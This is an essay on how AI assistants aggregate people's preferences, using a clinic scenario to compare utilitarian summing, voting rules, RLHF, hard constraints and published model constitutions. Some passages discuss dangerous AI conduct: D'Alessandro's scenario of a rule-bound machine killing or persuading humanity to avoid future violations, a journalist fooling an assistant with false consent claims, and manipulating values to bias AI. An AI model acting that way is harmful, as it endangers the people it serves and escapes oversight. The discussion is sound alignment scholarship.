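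Some of Harsanyi's allies have tried to derive his exclusion of antisocial preferences from the idea of adding up preferences, without a separate moral premise. The philosopher Robert Goodin tries to base it on the logic of making decisions this way. Dworkin argues that a utilitarian who weighs everyone's preferences equally must reject a Nazi's wish that some people's preferences count for less. Chang doubts that counting the Nazi's wish is contradictory. A utilitarian can think he is wrong, try to persuade him otherwise, and still include his wish at its proper strength, with a result that is repugnant but arithmetically consistent.

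T. M. Scanlon gives a clearer account of excluding sadistic preferences. Sadists may gain something when they get what they want, but their wishes have no claim on the rest of us, which Scanlon calls a moral judgement. The spectators enjoy the killing, but it would be wrong to kill a man for their enjoyment.

Kaplow and Shavell ask who gets to decide which preferences to leave out. Chang answers that one could ask this about any moral question, including whether to adopt welfarism, and that each of us has to decide it for ourselves. Readers of a law journal can do that, but at the clinic, the firm that sells the assistant decides for the nurse, the visitor and both patients. If the firm excludes the visitor's wish on the grounds that Ben should not lose out because of other people's malice, it also needs to decide whether he should lose out because of Ana's popularity.

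## Which moral choices remain for the designer?

Whether to leave out malice is only one of the decisions the firm has to make before its assistant can act on what people at the clinic want. The instruction to satisfy their preferences also leaves these questions open:

- Whose preferences count?
- Should the assistant go by what people want now, or by what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer?
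- When a person's preferences change, which version of her should it serve?
- How should it compare the strength of one person's preference with the strength of another's?
- Should a moral conviction count in the same way as an interest?

Russell is open about most of these questions, though a critic may complain that the word "preferences" sounds neutral while engineers settle them out of sight. His list of unsolved problems includes how a machine should act when it affects several people, how to compare their preferences, and which version of a changing person to help. In *The Future of AI*, a set of lecture slides, he adds people who do not exist yet and people who are unsure what they prefer. He also mentions altruism and sadism in the slides, but neither list includes the question of whether a moral conviction should count like an interest.

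Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorts such decisions into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers have to make these decisions at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the decisions concern how the AI would do so.

### Four people and one dose

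Suppose Ana and Ben each want the dose and do not care how the assistant chooses. Carol, the receptionist, cares only that the choice is fair. Dan is Ana's friend. The table shows how much each person values the three options. It also shows three ways of adding up those values.

| | Give the dose to Ana | Toss a coin | Give the dose to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 10 |
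| Carol | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dan | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Total of the raw numbers | 19 | 18.5 | 10 |
| Total after scaling each person from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Total for Ana and Ben only | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the designer adds the raw numbers, Ana gets the dose by half a point. If the designer first rescales them so that each person's favourite option gets 1 and the least favourite gets 0, the assistant tosses a coin. If the designer counts only the two patients, all three options tie, and the assistant may pick Ana because her room is nearer. The people and their preferences are the same each time, so the designer's method decides whether Ben gets a chance.

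### Who has a say

Leaving one person out can also change the result. Without Dan, the raw totals are 10, 14 and 10, so the toss wins. Without Carol, they are 19, 14.5 and 10, so Ana wins. A patient who will need the dose tomorrow is not in the table because she has not come to the clinic yet.

Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Driving faster gets them there sooner, but the people who live with the pollution have no say in the speed. On the entire-futures reply, those people's interests still count, but only as much as the passengers care about them.

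Developers of language models partly decide who counts when they choose whom to hire. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, asks people to compare pairs of answers, learns a score from their comparisons, and trains the model to score well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this training as applying an implicit rule for collective choice rather than discovering a uniquely correct score. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) derive the rule under simplified assumptions in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. On average, the trained system serves each person as well as it would if it picked one of the hired people at random for every question and answered as that person would, so whoever does most of the comparing gets most of the weight.

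### Now, later or on reflection

Suppose talking to Ben would make Dan care a little less about Ana getting the dose, so that his numbers would fall to 7, 3.5 and 0. The raw totals would then be 17 for Ana and 17.5 for the toss. Whether Ben gets a chance therefore depends on whether the assistant goes by what Dan wants now or what he would want after talking to Ben.

Going by what people want now is also difficult, because different ways of measuring it give different results. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns by watching her drive will speed, while a car that asks her how people should drive will save energy, and either result could be taken as her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The yearly rates ranged from −6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at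 which it does not matter at all. Much of the variation seems to come from how the rates were measured.

Some theorists would settle such conflicts by asking what a person would want after ideal reflection. The designer must then decide how long the person reflects and whether they do it alone or with others. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views, citing the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children. Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues (2024) raise a more practical worry in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They ask whether someone could use the power to "correct" people's answers to get rid of inconvenient ones.

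Preferences also change without special reflection. Suppose Carol values the toss at 4 today and will value it at 6 in ten years. The toss loses by 18.5 to 19 with today's value, but wins by 20.5 to 19 with the later value and by 19.5 to 19 with the average of the two. Russell mentions averaging a person's preferences over time as one possibility, but a designer would still have to choose the period and decide whether a conviction Carol gave up long ago should keep its weight.

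He also warns that a machine might mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. For example, an assistant could make Carol easier to satisfy by talking her out of caring about fairness. Outsiders could also mould preferences on a larger scale. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, counts Russell's idea of human compatibility among the approaches open to this kind of manipulation.

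### How strong is a preference?

So far we have assumed that everyone's raw numbers share a common scale, but preferences alone do not supply one. In expected utility theory, Carol's numbers only represent how she ranks lotteries. Multiplying them all by ten would not change any choice she makes for herself, but the toss would then win by 54.5 to 19.

Rescaling gives the same answer whatever units we start from, but it treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. Carol's wish for a fair procedure counts as much as Ana's wish to get well. It also makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the assistant could throw the dose away, which Ana, Ben and Dan value at 0 and Carol, who hates waste, values at −36. Her scale now runs from −36 to 4, so she scores giving the dose directly to either patient at 0.9 and the toss at 1. The rescaled totals become 2.9 for giving the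 dose to Ana, 2.5 for the toss and 1.9 for giving it to Ben. Ana now gets the dose without a toss, and Ben loses his chance, even though the assistant was never going to throw the dose away.

Using preferences over entire futures makes this problem worse, because each person's scale then runs from the worst future they can conceive to the best. If Carol is horrified by nuclear war, the differences between outcomes at the clinic take up only a tiny part of her scale. Somebody who cares about little besides Ana would have far more influence over who gets the dose.

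Data from current training methods do not help much. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. In both cases, people choose each answer half the time. They report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart, given some assumptions about how people choose.

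One common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses. If a person chooses the toss over picking Ana with probability *p*, the model sets the difference in value at ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That difference is about 2.2 for someone who chooses the toss 90 times in 100, and about 4.6 for someone who chooses it 99 times in 100. The second person may care twice as much, or may just have been paying more attention. The assumption can matter a great deal when people disagree more about the strength of their preferences than about their direction, as Wojtowicz and colleagues found when they used this model on data about who should receive a donated kidney.

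Even with a perfect common scale, the designer must still choose how to combine the numbers. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying the numbers, as some economists prefer, ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1. At the clinic, multiplication ranks the toss first, with 5 × 5 × 4 × 4.5 = 450 against 0. Carol's units don't affect the ranking, because multiplying her numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, but the result does depend on where each person's zero is.

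A designer could ignore how strong preferences are and use only rankings, as elections often do. Conitzer and colleagues show that three well-known voting rules can then each pick a different winner. In their example, 4 of 23 voters rank three options in the order ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA.

- Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
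- Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs starts from the majority verdicts, which form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). It drops the narrowest of them, A's win over B, so B comes first.

This is relevant to current systems because Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, standard reward learning ranks answers exactly as Borda count does.

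People may also lie about how much they care. If the raw numbers are used, Carol could get her toss by claiming to value it at 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine methods that remove this incentive, such as picking one person at random and doing what that person wants. If everyone at the clinic had an equal chance of being picked, Ana and Dan would each give the dose to Ana, Ben would take it himself, and Carol would toss a coin, so Ana's overall chance would be five in eight. No one gains by exaggerating, but the method ignores how much is at stake, so a large majority with a slight preference can seriously harm a few people.

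### A right beyond price

Comparing strengths is hardest with moral convictions. Ana can say what she would trade for the dose, perhaps a week in bed or half her savings. But suppose Carol believes that Ben has a right to a fair chance and that no benefit to others could justify denying him one. Rescaling gives her conviction a weight of 1, the same as Dan's fondness for Ana. If Ana had *m* friends like Dan, the totals would be 1 + *m* for giving Ana the dose and 2 + *m*/2 for the toss. Three such friends would be enough to outweigh what Carol regards as Ben's right.

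The designer could let Carol's conviction count *c* times as much, so that outweighing it would take more than 2*c* friends. If *c* is 1,000, it would take 2,001. Carol thinks no number would be enough, so no finite *c* represents her view correctly. If an engineer tried to learn *c* from her choices and she chose the toss every time, raising *c* would always improve the Bradley–Terry model's fit, so the engineer would have to set a limit.

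An infinite *c* would represent Carol's view correctly, but other people may hold the opposite view just as absolutely, as in the arena. In Baum's example, one person thinks nobody may ever pollute the environment excessively, and another thinks nobody may ever deny people the right to drive as they like. No machine can give both views infinite weight, and Baum accepts that giving it to neither would distort what both people believe.

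The strength of a preference may also be the wrong thing to measure, since how much Carol cares about the toss need not match how much the clinic owes Ben. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), that current methods treat judgements about whether something meets a particular norm as if they were preferences all things considered. Dan might well say that the toss is fairer, even though he would prefer that Ana get the dose. An assistant that recorded his answer as a preference would be wrong about what he wants.

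Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. Carol does some moral aggregation before the assistant sees her numbers, when she decides how fairness compares with everything else. Adding her total to Dan's is social aggregation, and it treats her conclusion about Ben's right as just another preference held by someone at the clinic.

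A designer who gave convictions priority would have to define what counts as a conviction. The visitor who wants Ben to go without might sincerely describe his dislike of Ben's family as a matter of principle.

### Every theory has to choose

Defenders of preference satisfaction can reply that other moral theories face the same difficulties. Baum agrees, though he is critical of building machines around society's views. A utilitarian maximising welfare has to decide whether future generations and AI systems count. A designer who builds in rights has to decide who has them and what to do when two rights conflict. The need to make such choices is therefore not an objection specific to Russell.

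This seems correct, and it is a reply to anyone who thinks a rival theory would spare the designer these choices. But it weakens a main attraction of Russell's approach, which was that engineers would not have to build an ethics into machines. Baum concludes that drawing on society's views at most reduces how much designers impose their own.

Designers can at least make their choices visible. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the designer set a floor below which no one's welfare may fall. If the floor at the clinic is 4, only the toss is acceptable, since picking either patient leaves someone with 0. They show that imposing a floor amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the table, counting Ben's numbers 1.2 times also selects the toss, because the totals become 19 for Ana, 19.5 for the toss and 12 for Ben.

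Wojtowicz and colleagues also studied the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot answers. Maximising the total left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. A floor prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. The researchers acknowledge that such settings "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and leave open who that should be.

### Could the assistant remain uncertain?

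Russell's machines start out uncertain about people's preferences, and a defender might want them to be uncertain about these questions of method too. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to adding the raw numbers and 0.4 to rescaling them first. The expected score is 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.2 for picking Ana and 0.6 × 18.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 12.1 for the toss, so Ana gets the dose. But the rescaled totals are small only because the scale runs from 0 to 1. If it ran from 0 to 10, the expected scores would be 19.4 for Ana and 21.1 for the toss, so the assistant would choose the toss. To weigh the two methods together, the assistant has to compare their units, which is the same problem it had with Carol and Dan.

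The assistant can learn whether Carol wants a toss by watching or asking her, but it is much less clear what it could observe to learn how much her wish ought to count. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and the later essay both point out that if a machine can never resolve its uncertainty about an objective, its problem is equivalent to one with a definite objective, the average of the possibilities. So an assistant that can learn nothing more about how to weigh people behaves as if its designer had fixed the weights, just as the designer fixes its starting assumptions about people's motives.

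The assistant might treat people's arguments about fairness as evidence, which is sensible, since people do learn from moral arguments. But somebody has to decide whose arguments count, and how much weight a good argument should have against a popular one.

### Voting on how to vote

The most natural defence is to extend the entire-futures reply. People care about procedures, and a method for combining preferences is one, so the assistant could ask everyone which method they prefer.

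Suppose the four people at the clinic know the table and care about methods only for their results. Adding the raw numbers gives the dose to Ana, while rescaling leads to a toss, so Ana and Dan want the raw numbers and Ben and Carol want rescaling. A simple vote ends in a tie. If the assistant instead asks how much each person would gain and adds up the answers, the winner is whichever method it used to add them. On the raw numbers, Ana and Dan's side wins by 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 to 5 + 4 = 9. On the rescaled numbers, Ben and Carol's side wins by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

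The result is different if people care about methods for their own sake. Carol may think that everyone should have an equal say even when this works against her. But then the assistant has to decide how much her view about methods counts against Dan's, so it needs a method for choosing methods. It could ask people about that too, but the same question would come up at every further level.

The regress stops if everyone agrees at some level, because any reasonable method gives the same answer when preferences are unanimous. Russell's slides describe one such case, from his work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai on a robot that serves people with different beliefs. Everyone can support a policy that gradually gives more weight to whoever predicts most accurately, because they all think they are right. Suppose Dan expects patients to resent coin tosses and Carol expects them to approve. Both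 might accept an assistant that gave more weight to whoever turned out to be right. But if that was Dan, his fondness for Ana would count for more because he forecast well, which has nothing to do with whether Ben deserves a chance.

Agreement also depends on whom the designer asks. If only Ana and Dan have a say, they agree to add up the raw numbers. Baum compares this to the question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Counting only men's preferences eventually produced the right answer, but women had a claim to vote before men wanted them to have it.

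## Does it matter whether an AI system holds fairness and rights as preferences or as rules?

The people at the clinic could agree on rules for the assistant instead of looking for the right way to add up preferences. Suppose they choose the rule "when two patients need the dose equally, toss a fair coin", and the firm builds an assistant that follows it. The assistant would toss the coin without working out how much anyone cares.

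In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those norms. In their view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which includes admitting that some choices are hard. If a woman were torn between teaching and surgery, the assistant would help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better for her. It would still learn what she prefers, but it would learn separately what counts as helping her.

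Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against preference satisfaction partly on the grounds that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons. A machine should therefore treat a preference as evidence of what someone cares about rather than as its goal. When a person's preferences change, or adapt to oppression as Ben's have, we need a further norm to decide which of them the machine should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any real developer would build a machine that served all of humanity impartially, or that the machine could do the necessary calculations. They expect a limited set of norms to be easier to follow and debate.

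They wrongly cite Russell among researchers who aim at self-regarding preferences, since his definition includes concern for grandchildren and strangers. Their better objection is that a machine serving preferences that take other people and social norms into account still treats those preferences as basic, even when the norms behind them are oppressive.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), defend the related view that alignment means treating people's claims fairly. They argue that following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless are both incomplete goals for an AI system that affects several parties. They also think neither goal takes seriously the need to justify a system's actions to the people they affect. They would instead align AI with principles produced by fair processes.

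Their point about justification also applies to preference satisfaction. Suppose Ben asks why Ana got the dose. "The total was higher because she has eight friends" may be accurate, but it gives him little reason to accept the result. He could accept "You had equal claims and the coin came up heads" even though he lost.

### Preferring that the machine follow a rule

A defender of the entire-futures reply can answer that whether the assistant follows a norm is part of what happens in a future. If people want the assistant to follow a rule of tossing the coin, or to be able to justify its choice to Ben, they prefer futures in which this is true.

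*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a case in which most users would enjoy a language model that writes stories in breach of copyright. The developer could give copyright holders a veto, which would protect them equally whether it was justified by principles or by preferences. One justification comes from Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. But the paper allows that the veto might instead be a policy that everyone would prefer on reflection.

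If two assistants would do the same thing in every possible situation, Ben cannot tell from their behaviour which of them follows a rule. They differ in the explanation of why he gets a fair chance, much as a ranking can reproduce a duty without explaining it. But we can only observe that they agree in the cases that have come up. Two assistants that have both tossed coins for a year may act differently when more is at stake, when one of them makes a bad estimate, or when people change their minds.

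A preferentist can also accept an AI system that follows rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system uses from the standard by which we judge the results. The firm might believe that only preferences ultimately matter and still find that people get more of what they want from an assistant that tosses coins by rule, because it is predictable and hard to manipulate. This is probably the preferentist's best position. But it departs from Russell's first principle, because the machine follows a rule, and people's preferences are only the firm's reason for giving it that rule.

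### Penalties and constraints

Suppose the assistant loses 100 points whenever it hands over a file without the patient's consent. It will refuse to do this for a gain of 50 points but agree for a gain of 150. An assistant under a constraint against doing this excludes every option that involves it, then chooses the best of the rest, so it refuses both times.

The two assistants behave identically when outcomes are certain, some permitted option is always available, and no breach gains more than 100 over the best permitted option. For example, if nobody can offer the clinic more than 80 for a file, the penalty works as well as a ban. A firm that tested both assistants under these conditions would find no difference.

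Some constraints limit a risk instead of forbidding an act. Suppose the clinic accepts at most one expected leak a year. The assistant can send three batches of records over a fast but leaky network, and each batch adds half an expected leak, so it sends only the two most useful batches. Another assistant has no limit but loses 50 points per expected leak, or 25 per batch, so it sends every batch that gains more than 25 points.

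| | Gain from the urgent, routine and optional batches | Batches the assistant sends under the limit | Batches it sends under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 80, 40, 10 | Urgent and routine | Urgent and routine |
| Epidemic | 800, 400, 100 | Urgent and routine | All three |
| Quiet year | 8, 4, 1 | Urgent and routine | None |

In a normal year, any penalty between 20 and 80 per expected leak gives the same policy as the limit. In the epidemic, the penalty would have to be between 200 and 800, so no single penalty matches the limit in both years.

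It is not obvious which assistant the clinic should want. Sending the optional batch in the epidemic produces a larger gain than sending the urgent batch in a normal year, so perhaps the assistant should send it. In the quiet year, the assistant can risk a whole leak under the limit for a total gain of 12, which seems careless. The penalty gives better results if a leak is just a harm to weigh against the gains. But patients who think they have a right to privacy may object that the clinic isn't entitled to expose them to more risk because other people would gain a lot.

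Errors also affect the two designs differently. Suppose 10,000 people ask for files they have no right to see, and the true gain from handing over each file is 50. The assistant's estimates of that gain are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 20. An assistant with a penalty of 100 will hand over the roughly 62 files whose estimated gain exceeds 100. An assistant under a constraint will hand over none if it recognises every request as a breach. If it mistakes one request in 200 for a permitted disclosure, it will hand over 50 files, though the assistant with the penalty could make that mistake too.

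The journalist can exploit either kind of error. With the first assistant, he has a reason to exaggerate how much good his story will do. Exaggerating won't help him with the second, so he would do better to claim that Ben has consented.

Constraints don't help a machine choose when every option violates them. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers adding a ban on serious harm to a machine's other goals. If the ban covers every act with some chance of causing serious harm, it covers nearly everything, and the machine can't act. If it covers only acts above some level of risk, the machine has no basis for choosing between two acts that both exceed it. A machine forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction needs such a basis, and a penalty that grows with the harm provides one.

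A designer could combine a ban that applies whenever some permitted option exists with penalties for when none does. The designer would still have to decide how to treat acts that carry a small risk of violating a duty. According to D'Alessandro, the philosopher Mitch Barrington thinks an adequate theory should, among other things, forbid an act that is likely enough to violate a duty, whatever the consequences, but let good consequences justify a small enough risk. D'Alessandro says no theory of this kind has yet won wide acceptance.

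### Dangerous rules

D'Alessandro's main argument is that a machine with plausible moral rules may still be unsafe, meaning that it may do people undue harm and, in the worst case, cause their extinction. Duty-based theories forbid harming people, so they look like a promising basis for safe machines. But many also hold that avoiding harm matters much more than providing benefits, which can lead to an alarming conclusion.

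1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. To cause pain is to harm someone, and to cause pleasure is to benefit them.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits to the child are not likely to be dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

A machine that accepted this conclusion might just decline to help anyone have children, since duties of this kind are usually about one's own acts. But it might expect people to use it to create enormous future populations, for example by colonising the galaxy. If it also wanted to minimise its own violations over time, D'Alessandro thinks it would readily neutralise everyone alive now to avoid a high probability of helping to create around 10²³ more people. The nurse had a similar choice when she could send one file on Monday to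 stop herself from sending five on Tuesday. A machine that may not commit any violation, even to prevent more of its own later, could still try to talk people out of having children, and might succeed if it were superhumanly persuasive.

Even a fair lottery can be dangerous. Some philosophers deny that more deaths are worse than fewer, and they could choose whom to save by a lottery weighted by the size of each group. D'Alessandro points out that if the choice is between extinction and the loss of half of humanity, this lottery gives extinction a one-in-three chance. A lottery is a good way to choose between Ana and Ben, but nobody should want a machine to take that risk of extinction for the sake of a fair procedure.

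These scenarios require a machine that applies one moral theory to everything it does, even when the theory has monstrous implications. Most people would take such implications as evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on a machine to do the same. However, an assistant with rules about doses and patients' files doesn't have to decide whether people should have children. D'Alessandro's argument is therefore stronger against giving a machine a complete moral theory than against giving it norms for a particular role.

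*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that machines could sometimes follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, since real negotiations are slow and may fail. This raises a problem because, as D'Alessandro notes, much depends on a contractualist theory on whose objections the machine considers reasonable. If the machine is certain of its principles, it may regard everyone who disagrees as irrational and conclude that all reasonable people agree with it.

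None of this shows that preference satisfaction is safer. D'Alessandro points out that standard consequentialist theories recommend dangerous acts whenever they maximise expected utility. But Russell's machine starts out uncertain about what people want, which often gives it a reason to let them switch it off. A machine that is sure of its rules lacks that reason, so it needs a separate rule requiring it to allow this.

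### When people change their minds

Suppose a coin toss takes staff time worth 10 to the clinic, and the people affected value the toss at 12 in total. An assistant that satisfies their preferences tosses the coin. Then a rumour that the coin is rigged lowers the total to 9, so the assistant stops tossing for some weeks, until the rumour dies down. Ben loses his chance at the dose during that time, though his claim to it is as good as before. An assistant that follows a rule to toss the coin keeps tossing throughout.

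But bad rules persist too. Suppose another clinic has a rule that patients from the next town go last, and everybody at the clinic has come to find it shameful. An assistant that satisfies their preferences would drop the practice as soon as it learned this, while one that follows the rule would keep putting those patients last until somebody changed it. Stability is an advantage only if the rule is better than current opinion, and the assistant cannot learn that from the rule alone.

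A preferentist could say that people want their fair procedures to be stable, and that the assistant should therefore ignore short-lived changes of opinion. That would protect Ben during the rumour, but not if people gradually stopped caring about stability as well.

Written rules are easier for outsiders to check than preferences. If Ben knows that the assistant must toss a coin when needs are equal, he can ask for the record of the toss and complain if there wasn't one. To check an assistant that adds up preferences, he would need to know how much everyone cares, which they may not want to tell him, and how the firm compared their answers. If he found no error, he could only complain about what his neighbours want or how the firm weighs it. The firm could reduce this difference by publishing its method and letting an auditor see the data.

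Being able to read an AI system's rules may not be enough to justify its decisions. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that all the leading ways to align AI have serious problems, including training on human feedback and on written principles. They think none of these methods adequately justifies a controversial decision, or makes it politically legitimate, when people reasonably disagree. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to involving people in training and more to holding AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about.

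Schuster and Kilov take unelected officials as their model. They argue that we generally accept the decisions of public health officials because democratic institutions indirectly oversee them and because the officials can give reasonable justifications, which people can contest. By this standard, Ben needs a rule he can quote and also somebody who has to answer his complaint and can put things right. An assistant that satisfies preferences could also operate under such oversight, but it would have to offer him a better justification than the total preference satisfaction its decision produces.

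People also have to choose the rules, and their choice depends on what they know about their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI system. Some knew what position they would occupy, while others chose without knowing, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Those behind the veil more often chose a principle that gave priority to the worst off, and more often endorsed it on reflection. The researchers attribute the difference to greater concern for fairness rather than to politics or attitudes to risk.

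At the clinic, this would be like asking people to choose a rule before they know whether they will be Ana, Ben or one of Ana's friends. A preferentist can say that the veil only reveals another set of preferences. But someone has to decide that these should count for more than the preferences people have once they know their position, and the usual reason is that choosing behind the veil is fairer. The studies concern how people select principles, not whether a machine trained on those principles would behave more fairly than one trained on preferences.

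In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin make the related suggestion that a form of contractualism centred on impartial deliberation could both identify principles for AI and guide a machine's own moral reasoning. If the machine did the deliberating, Ben would presumably want to know how it had represented his side.

### Constitutions and chains of command

Developers of language models publish standards for their models' behavior that combine fixed rules with the weighing of competing considerations. Anthropic published its first "constitution" for its Claude models in 2023. Fortune (2026) describes it as a list of principles from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had trouble applying the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to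 SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026).

The legal scholar Yuval Shany describes the 2026 constitution as an 84-page document that combines hard constraints, which are things Claude should never do, with considerations for Claude to weigh in other cases. For example, Anthropic wants Claude never to give significant help with a bioweapons attack, but to reason with nuance about the values at stake when avoiding harm more generally.

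The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* handles conflicts through a chain of command, which gives each instruction or policy a level of authority. OpenAI's own instructions come first, then those of developers who build on the model, then those of users. The model should put the safety rule ahead of a user's request for help making a bomb. But if a user asks the model to make fun of him, it should generally do so, because his request has more authority than the default policy against abuse. There are relatively few rules that no one can override with an instruction.

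Both schemes set a few constraints and leave a larger range of cases in which the model weighs considerations or does what people ask. A similar assistant at the clinic might never disclose a file without consent, toss a coin unless the staff had told it otherwise, and do whatever people preferred in other matters.

Writing a rule as a hard constraint does not guarantee that it will work as one in the trained model. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. If a system learns from rankings, a ban may work roughly like a heavy penalty, which strong enough opposing pressure could outweigh. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification.

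Training on human feedback also blurs the distinction between preferences and rules because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the preferences that developers collect are often judgements about a norm such as truthfulness. So even if we know whether a developer describes the training as based on preferences or on rules, we cannot tell whether the model will treat the norm as a penalty or a constraint. A better test would be to raise the stakes and see whether the model still follows the norm.

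Anthropic also tries to explain its constraints, because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them". In ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, a sceptical columnist takes this line as an invitation to debate. An assistant that understands why patients' files are private can handle a kind of file that the privacy rule doesn't mention. But if it keeps the rule only because it agrees with the reasons, a clever journalist might persuade it that those reasons don't apply to him.

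These documents are easy to inspect, but they were not negotiated in the way Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. In an article on the University of Oxford's website, Shany credits Anthropic with a meaningful contribution to transparency and notes that the constitution even says the company's own interests generally take precedence over those of users. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that an earlier revision moved all the rules inside the chain of command, so whoever is at the top can change the rest. If the clinic's firm wrote its rules in the same way, Ben could quote them in a complaint, but he could get them changed only by persuading the firm.
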